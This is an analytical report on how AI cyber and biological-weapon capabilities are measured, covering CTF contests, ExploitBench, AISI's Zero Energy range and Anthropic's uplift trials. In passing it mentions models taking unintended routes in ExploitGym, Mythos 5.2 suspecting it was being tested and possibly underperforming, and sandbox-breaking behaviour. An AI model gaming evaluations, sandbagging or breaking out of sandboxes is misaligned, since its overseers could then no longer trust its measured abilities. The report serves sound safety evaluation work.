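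The AI vs. Humans contest, held in March 2025, had 20 challenges over 48 hours. The organizers chose the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. One of those four came from a team that had spent about 500 hours developing its harness, and another came from a participant who had spent 17 hours.

The best agent finished in the top 5% of 403 registered teams. That rank slightly overstates its performance, since most of the registered teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 13%. The organisers had also made the competition easier for the agents by leaving out challenges that required interaction with another machine.

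About two-thirds of the 62 challenges in a second contest a week later, Cyber Apocalypse, required interacting with other machines. 8,129 human teams registered, and the best AI agent solved 20 challenges, finishing in about the top 10%. Palisade's own agent, based on Claude Code, solved only five, after solving 19 out of 20 the week before. Its harness was not built to interact with other machines. If Palisade had been the only entrant, the contest would have produced a very low estimate of what AI agents could do.

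Petrov and Volkov also used the human results to express the agents' ability as a length of time. They estimated that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a typical human participant an hour. This is easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark, but the hour is spent on a contest puzzle, and agents have improved a great deal since the estimate was made.

### Contests between assisted and unassisted teams

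The security training company Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, called NeuroGrid, in November 2025. It published the results in March 2026 in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. The analysis covers 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents, all of which attempted at least one of 36 challenges during a 72-hour contest.

On average, the AI-assisted teams' success rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.3 among the top 10% of teams and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Three challenges went unsolved by every AI-assisted team.

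The figure of 3.2 depends on Hack The Box's method, which was to calculate a ratio for each challenge and then average the ratios. A challenge that 10% of the AI-assisted teams and 2% of the human teams solved would contribute a ratio of 5, although nearly everyone failed it. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the overall success rates were 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to train their staff to work with AI.

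Humans supervised the AI-assisted teams, and some may have contributed more than others. In *Neurogrid CTF*, one entrant, 0ca (2025), describes starting the agents, watching for them to stop, and encouraging them to try something new when they gave up. The agents finished fifth, with 38 of the 45 flags (some challenges had more than one), and 0ca solved nothing by hand. This supervision was light, but a model acting alone would have nobody to tell it to continue.

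NeuroGrid is more relevant to misuse because it includes humans, and misuse involves a person and a model working together. It still does not measure uplift, because the teams chose whether to use agents, and people who can set up a group of AI agents for a hacking contest may be better than average at hacking. Measuring uplift would require randomly assigning similar people to work with or without the agents.

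### Exploits for real software

Other benchmarks use real flaws instead of planted ones. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws that developers had already fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed version together with the fix, which shows where the flaw is. It must use the flaw to take control of the program within 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action.

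Most CTF benchmarks record only success or failure, but ExploitBench checks for 16 capabilities, arranged in five stages. The model must first reach the flawed code and then make the flaw cause a visible fault. Next it must gain limited control inside a protective barrier, and then get past the barrier. In the last stage, it takes over the program and runs commands of its choice.

Scoring each stage shows how far a failed attempt got. None of the eight publicly available models completed the last stage in the main test, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given them all zero. But all eight reached the flawed code in nearly every case. Four of them each gained limited control inside the barrier for 10 to 16 of the flaws, while the other four rarely got that far. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, completed the last stage for 18 of the 41 flaws.

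On the first leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 capabilities out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview received automatic messages from the test software, such as a reminder to keep going, and scored 9.55 without them. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly describes these messages as occasional human hints.

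To guard against shortcuts, Lee and Brumley used a grader that changes details of the target between checks. This defeated 429 submissions that relied on a fixed value. They do not claim to have ruled out memorisation, because solutions to some of the flaws are public. In at least one case, however, memorisation is unlikely, because Mythos Preview succeeded with a method that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

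Lee and Brumley warn against treating the scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed. ExploitBench does not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the target is running, or whether it gets past security software. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the results might not carry over to web applications. The scores could understate or overstate a model's ability against other software. V8 has unusually strong defences, so a model that fails against it might succeed against ordinary software, but other kinds of software may require different skills.

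GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score within four months of the benchmark's release in May 2026. OpenAI obtained its results with access intended for defensive security work, so an ordinary user could not get as much from the model. The perfect score also means the benchmark cannot measure further improvement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had earlier scored close to the maximum on many of the older security benchmarks, which hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits until harder tests appeared.

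ExploitGym, another benchmark based on real software, contains 898 flaws, and the model has to use the specified one to recover a flag. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview recovered 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The other 69 do not count towards its main score. Whether they should be treated as shortcuts depends on what the model used instead. If it used a different flaw in the real software, the exploit would be just as useful to an attacker, and the main score understates the danger. A success that relied on a weakness in the test setup would show little about what the model could do outside the test.

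### The parts of a plan in a CTF task

A CTF player has much less to decide than the museum thieves, because the organisers supply the objective, the target and the tools. The player needs no money or accomplices. In most CTF benchmarks nobody defends the system, although attack-and-defence contests do include opponents.

Finding a way in requires real planning on a small scale. The player has to guess where the weakness might be, test the guess, and try something else if it is wrong. Many challenges also require several steps in the right order. But the player knows that a weakness exists, and usually what kind of challenge it is. A failed attempt takes a little time or money and doesn't alert anyone. ExploitBench even gives the player the flaw, but exploiting it is much harder.

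In the records that Milner and colleagues analysed, the models spent about 52% of their steps gathering information about the target, 19% looking for weaknesses, and 15% exploiting them. Less than 2% of the steps came after the exploit, and most of those were spent reading the flag. A real intruder would have much more to do at that point, such as finding something valuable, staying unnoticed, and turning access into money or damage. Cyber ranges include some of this work, but a CTF task ends once the player has the flag.

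A high CTF score is therefore most worrying when someone else can supply the rest of the plan. A criminal group that already has a target and a way to profit, but no one who can write an exploit, could gain a great deal from a model that is good at these tasks. For a model acting alone, the same score leaves most of the plan untested. Low scores are only partly reassuring, even after thorough testing. A model that fails every challenge might still help to choose a victim or deceive an employee, because the tasks involve neither.

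## Open-endedness: tests without a planted solution

Unlike CTF players, real intruders have to choose a target themselves, and it may have no weakness that they can use. Open-endedness is the degree to which planners have to settle such things for themselves. Four questions help to describe how open a task is:

- Who chose the goal?
- Who listed the options?
- Is a solution known to exist?
- Who decides what counts as success?

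The Tower of Hanoi is closed in all four respects. Its rules set the goal and the legal moves, every version has a solution, and anyone can check the final position. The museum thieves' plan is open in all four, because they choose the painting, devise their own ways of getting it, cannot be sure any will work, and decide for themselves whether a lesser painting would do.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

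Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, wrote about this difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Simon called a problem well structured if it comes with a definite test for any proposed solution and a way to represent every situation the solver could reach and every move the solver could make. An ill-structured problem lacks some of this. Simon did not think a sharp line separated the two.

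One of his examples was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes determine very little of the design at the start. The architect works on one part at a time, and each part brings further requirements to mind. At any moment the architect has a fairly well-structured problem to solve, although the whole job is ill-structured.

Simon argued that open-ended work is largely made up of small, well-defined problems. If he was right, toy tasks are more relevant to open-ended planning than they look. But he also saw merit in the claim that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving it. In a toy task, the designer has already done the structuring.

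In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems in city planning and social policy, such as street crime, "wicked", meaning tricky rather than immoral. Nobody can state a wicked problem definitively, list the permissible solutions, or say when the work is finished. Solutions are better or worse, not right or wrong, and every attempt has lasting consequences. For example, a city cannot easily remove a motorway after building it to see how it works.

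A plan to cause serious harm has some of these features. Nobody can list all the ways to go about it, and a failed attempt may warn the victim. But it may be easier in some ways than planning a city. Wicked problems are hard partly because the people affected disagree about what would be an improvement, and an attacker doesn't have to satisfy them. An attacker can also look for the easiest of many targets, while a test usually provides only one. So openness can make a real plan either harder or easier than a test.

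### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, first adapted public capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks for its cyber evaluations, then began building its own cyber ranges. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that CTF tasks were unrealistic, limited in complexity, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

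The early ranges still had planted solutions. AISI describes them as simulated networks whose weaknesses experts arranged into a chain of attack steps. The model started with access to the network and had to find the chain. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18.

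The next results came in May. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the true success rate had not changed.

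The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the full simulation. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had not tuned its tests for open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a cheap model could afford many more attempts.

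Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but it was harder for models than The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts in May. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had reported that models were getting stuck on the ordinary computing steps, not on the industrial controls, so their earlier failures were no evidence that they lacked skill with industrial equipment.

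AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The planted chain is one reason for caution, but it also lets testers count how many steps a failed attempt completed, which they could not do without a known route.

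### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a range with no planted chain. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British authority on cyber defence, helped review the design.

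Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network in three separately managed parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its defences included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The model started without any login details, and the testers told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part. It proved it had done so by recovering a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password.

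According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path on their own in a network whose security design experts have reviewed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the goal, but it took this from another outlet's summary.

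GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) concludes that the two Astra models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by "identifying attack paths that we did not intentionally place".

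Press accounts give different times for this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Help Net Security gives 15.4. Engadget's report shows that the first figure is for the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the second is for the median run, which took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The median is the better guide to how long one attempt will take, but the fastest time is more relevant to an attacker who can start a dozen attempts at once and needs only one to finish.

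GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, although a model with a true success rate of 78% would also do this about one time in twenty. A more serious limit is that every run used the same network. The runs show that the model could reliably break into Zero Energy, but one network is a sample of one for judging whether it could break into similar networks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. The model had nearly completed The Last Ones, so its skill at following a planted chain was not enough for Zero Energy. But Zero Energy has no planted chain and has stronger defences, and either difference could have stopped the model. To find out which did, AISI would need two versions of the same network, only one of them with a planted chain.

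The records of the successful runs are more informative about openness. According to the technical report, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they had learned from different systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on any of its earlier ranges. Nobody had listed these options for the models, and a list of standard techniques would probably not have been enough on a well-defended network.

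This is closer than a CTF score to the "devise and execute" condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability. The target was hardened, the models worked alone, and at least some of their methods were new. But the goal was much more specific than the high-level goal in the definition, and the target existed only in a test.

### From Zero Energy to a real company

Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a well-run company. The most awkward was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at the start. AISI says the models therefore began from a position of "assumed compromise", as if someone had already got them inside, though still without passwords. So Zero Energy is little evidence that either model could get into a company's network from the internet.

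The mistake does less damage to comparisons with The Last Ones, where models also start with access to the network. It is also a small example of how real networks become vulnerable. According to Diario TI, AISI's own review missed the error, and companies miss such errors too. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to isolate the network better in the next version and test models starting both outside and inside it. Mathur also calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", but AISI used that description for The Last Ones.

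The simulation lacked some protections. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login details, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Software monitored for attacks, but no person or AI system responded to them. A security team could have cut the models off halfway through, which would have changed the value of the whole plan.

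Other omissions could bias the result either way. The network was small, had no real users, and did not rely on cloud services, which most organisations now use. A larger network with cloud services might have been harder for the models to navigate, but larger networks also tend to have forgotten machines, old software and employees who can be tricked, any of which might have given the models an easier way in.

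AISI had also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its public models from helping with attacks, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra. Safeguards would matter less to someone who had stolen the model's weights, and the protection they give may not last. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects models that anyone can download to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that they lag the leading models by four to six months. Users can often remove the safeguards from such models.

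However, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on them, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI also thinks the unfamiliar behaviour in the test points to abilities beyond those it reported.

The twelve successes set a minimum for GPT-6.2 Astra's performance only on a network with those protections missing and nobody responding. AISI's statement is compatible with its list of caveats, because the models may be more capable than the test showed and may still be unable to compromise a well-defended company.

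Infosecurity Magazine quotes the NCSC's Haigh as warning that the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

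This last judgement is reasonable. A criminal who wants money needs only to find some companies with weaker defences than Zero Energy's, not to break into every company or a particular one, and the NCSC knows more about how common such companies are than AISI's test could show. But the judgement rests on Haigh's expertise, not on a trial against real networks. It also doesn't cover what would happen after the break-in. Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable, but this helps only if the defenders react in time.

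### FrontierCyber and real systems

FrontierCyber asks models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware instead of a simulated target. Its developer, Irregular, is a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular sets a concrete objective for each challenge but does not plant a flaw, so a successful model has usually found one that the system's makers did not know about.

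The lack of a planted solution makes scoring harder. Designers of a CTF task know the solution and can judge how hard the task is, but Irregular has to predict a challenge's difficulty before anyone has solved it. A model may also fail because the system has no exploitable flaw. Irregular scores partial progress as well as complete success, as ExploitBench does.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at three of the four predicted levels of difficulty:

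| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

The predictions were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and both models scored higher on Hard than on Medium. Researchers had made a similar mistake with River Crossing when they judged difficulty by the number of pairs. Irregular's experts may have predicted what would be hard for people, or the levels may contain too few challenges for the smaller differences to mean much. Either way, success on Hard challenges does not show that a model has reached a fixed level of ability.

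The possible absence of a flaw also affects what a score means. If only 30% of the systems in a test contain an exploitable flaw, a model that finds every flaw will score 30%, the same as a model that misses seven out of ten when every system contains one. This difference hardly matters for estimating the danger to similar systems, because a real attacker faces the same uncertainty, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much the model could improve. The failures on Elite challenges could mean that both models lack the skill, or that some of those systems have no flaw to find.

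A low overall score can also hide serious successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, but that the model also found and exploited previously unknown, high-impact flaws in several real systems. An attacker who uses the model against one chosen product will probably fail, but has much better prospects if any vulnerable product will do.

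Irregular designed FrontierCyber, ran the tests and published the scores. Its business depends on demand for this kind of testing, so it benefits if people see the benchmark as important and take the risks seriously. The figures need independent confirmation, which will be difficult if the flaws have to stay secret until someone fixes them.

In a related test, AISI staff used several leading models over two weeks to look for configuration errors in the copy of AISI's research platform that it uses to test changes. They found and fixed several real problems. This is good evidence that models can help find weaknesses that nobody planted. But AISI's specialists were directing the search in a system they knew, and finding an error is only the beginning of an attack.

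### Research questions and human judges

In all of these cyber tests, success is fairly easy to check. The model either recovers the administrator's password data or it doesn't. Scientific research is harder to check, because a program can run without errors and produce results even though the study fails to answer its question.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

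Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Still, the outcome fits Simon's account. The agents could do the well-defined parts of the work, but the people best placed to judge the whole thought it fell short. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would have made the agents look much more successful.

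How relevant this is to harmful planning depends on the plan. Developing a new weapon might require the same kind of scientific judgement, such as noticing that an experiment has not tested what it was supposed to. A fraud or a break-in may need much less of it. An attacker doesn't have to convince a reviewer that the work is sound, and a clumsy plan can still succeed, so the rejected papers are weak evidence that the agents would fail at plans of that kind.

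### The openness that remains untested

The tests differ mainly in whether anyone knows that a solution exists:

| Test | Who chose the goal? | Who listed the options? | Is a solution known to exist? | Who decides what counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | AISI | Nobody, but AISI arranged the steps of one route | Yes, AISI planted it | AISI, by checking completed steps |
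| Zero Energy | AISI | Nobody, within the simulated network | Not before the models found one | AISI, by checking the recovered password data |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Nobody, within the chosen system | Not usually | Irregular, by objectives set in advance |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Nobody | Probably, since people had already studied the questions | The same authors, by judgement |

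Someone other than the model chose the goal in every case, so the tests omit that step. The omission matters most for a model acting alone, which would have to turn a vague aim into an achievable objective.

The models could invent methods, but only within limits the testers set. On Zero Energy, a model could not abandon the fictional company for a less careful competitor, telephone an employee, or buy a stolen password. These limits make the test safe, but they may also make it harder than real crime. Designers could relax them a little by simulating several companies with different defences, giving the model a broad aim, and letting it choose where to begin.

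The testers also decide what counts as success. A real planner often has to choose between accepting a partial result and risking another attempt, as the museum thieves do when the van breaks down. A model on a cyber range doesn't face this choice, because only the stated goal earns full marks and extra attempts carry no risk of arrest.

These tests also don't measure whether a model can recognise that a plan is hopeless. A model in a test has good reason to assume that the task is possible, even without being told, because people rarely set impossible tasks. That assumption encourages persistence, which helped on Zero Energy, where there was a way in. On a network with no way in, a competent attacker would eventually stop and choose another target, but a model that did so would get the same score as one that wasted its whole budget.

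## Written plans judged by experts

Evaluators can't safely test a plan to spread a disease the way they can test a cyberattack plan on a cyber range. Some therefore ask for a written plan and have experts judge whether it would succeed.

Evaluators usually run a controlled experiment. They write a scenario that describes an attacker's aims and resources, then divide participants into a group that can use an AI system and the internet and a control group that can use only the internet. Everyone writes a plan within a time limit, and experts grade the plans against a rubric that lists what a sound plan must contain. The difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift. Anthropic's reasons for testing models this way are that a quiz doesn't show whether people can apply what a model knows, and that the fair comparison is with the easiest alternative, the internet.

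A written plan can cover parts of the museum thieves' work that puzzles and CTF tasks leave out, such as getting what they need for the theft and avoiding the police. But nobody carries out the plan, so its mistakes have no effects. The grader has to imagine, for example, what the thieves would do if their van broke down.

### RAND's red-team exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial at RAND, an American research organisation. The trial used two language models from the summer of 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

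Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the teams' plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score by multiplying them and taking the square root. One team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37, where an ordinary average would have given 2.88. This method suits a plan that would fail if either half failed.

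The teams without a model averaged 3.52, and those with one averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 64% of the time. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which began at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help with planning such an attack.

Twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect on scores that runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the models could have helped somewhat without the trial detecting it. One model also refused many detailed questions, so its teams' scores partly reflect its safeguards.

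Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. Of three teams they had added with different backgrounds, two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored highest, although the researchers attribute its success mostly to careful reading of published research. Only four experts graded that plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

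### Anthropic's trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. Much of the later evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models.

For the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Both models had their safeguards removed.

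Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing the assisted group's score by the control group's, and got 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

No plan could have reached the upper limit, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have produced an uplift of only 4. The ratio is also imprecise because the groups were small. Anthropic reports the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that is the uncertainty in the group's average, varying the average within that range would put Opus 4's uplift anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3.

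Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to stop it from working. A plan with nine of its ten essential steps right can score 90% and still be useless, so the number of critical failures may be more informative than the score.

Anthropic set a limit for both in a harder trial, which it described in November 2025 in the card for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic asked PhD-level participants to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult task in virology, using a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. An uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would count as an important sign of growing ability. The results improved with each model:

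| Model | Average score | Uplift | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, up from two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time also raised the control group's score, from about 0.27 to 0.34, so the uplift barely changed even though the assisted group's score rose by a third.

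Claude Mythos Preview did better again in April 2026. *Section 2*, an independent summary of part of its system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the rubric had not changed, 4.3 was below the limit Anthropic set in November, though no participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, perhaps only because its participants were less able. In a separate trial, the graders found no plan for a catastrophic attack that was both likely to succeed and heavily reliant on the model's help.

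### Known and novel methods

Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make or obtain known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce experts.

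Experts can grade a plan based on a known method by comparing it with work that succeeded, but they have no such work to compare a novel method with. One way Anthropic has approached this is by asking models about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, though it regards these questions as a weak proxy. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on them, or 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic considered the lower figure more faithful because someone planning harm could not tell which answers were right. This is an important difference from hacking, where an attacker who makes 30 attempts can usually see which one worked.

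Anthropic also asks people to work with a model on open-ended scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements, each had 16 participants. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

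Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to Anthropic, the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Saving three weeks on a plan that won't work is of little use to an attacker, though it could matter to one who can repair the plan.

The time estimates and the participants' statements are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and such opinions can be badly wrong. In RAND's exercise, one team reported that its model had supplied the information it needed, but that team's plan scored lowest of the main twelve. Mythos 5.2 may also have performed below its full ability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, more often than earlier Claude models, it expressed suspicion of being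 tested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated definition of the threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old definition covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one requires it to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new definition. The same plans with the same grades could therefore lead to different decisions under the old and new definitions.

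### Carrying out the ideas

All these trials rest on the assumption that a plan experts rate highly is more likely to work. The closest direct test of that assumption comes from harmless research on language models. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated.

People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Si and colleagues assigned each idea at random to one of 43 experienced researchers, within the topics that the researcher had chosen. The researchers did not know who or what had written their idea. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.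 The average scores, out of 10, were:

| Measure | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas went from scoring higher than the human ideas to scoring lower, but when each idea was counted once, the final difference could have been due to chance.

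The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would score better after execution. For overall quality, the correlation between scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These estimates are rough because there were so few projects, and the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3 for AI ideas or above 0.5 for human ideas. Having different reviewers at the two stages also added noise.

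The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before execution, many reviewers judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. Afterwards, they could see that a method hardly improved on a simple alternative or was too expensive to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

Like research ideas, harmful plans combine many steps and depend on facts that the writer can't check at a desk. But some of the research ideas failed because they did not improve on existing methods, whereas a burglary only has to succeed. A criminal could also change the central method if it proved weak, which Si and colleagues did not allow. In these respects, their study may exaggerate how often a promising harmful plan would disappoint.

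In other respects, a harmful plan should be harder to judge than the researchers' plans were. Nobody was trying to stop the researchers, and their reviewers worked in a field where people try out new ideas all the time. Experts on biological attacks have very few past cases to learn from. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records only 36 biological attacks, with a median of zero deaths, among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

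Si and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat an expert's rating, high or low, as a forecast. If ratings barely separate good ideas from bad ones, a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is weaker evidence than it seems that a plan would fail. However, their study tested an old model on one kind of research, and the gap between ratings and results may be smaller for newer models or for plans that follow a known method.

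Psychologists have studied malevolent creativity, the invention of harmful ideas. In a test that Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues introduced in *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, participants read about someone treating them unfairly and think of as many original ways to take revenge as they can. People with more antagonistic personalities and people who were better at producing creative ideas in general tended to score higher. In the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, a questionnaire by Hao and colleagues, people report how often they think up new ways to hurt or trick others, and their scores correlate with aggression. These results link the tests to personality and self-reports, not to success in carrying out a harmful plan. The tests also don't separate ability from willingness, because a kind person may score low without lacking imagination.

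### What graders miss

Experts often disagree about a plan. RAND had its experts discuss their scores, starting with the expert who had given the lowest, then the one who had given the highest, and then the others. Everyone could then revise their scores, which generally fell. The discussion may have exposed real flaws, but the fall may also reflect the order of speaking, since the harshest critic always spoke first. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between experts who have worked separately.

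Anthropic found human grading unreliable even for 33 questions about biological weapons. The shortage of graders for such specialised work makes the problem worse. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but points out that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one of three graders scores a plan three points below the other two, the average falls by one point.

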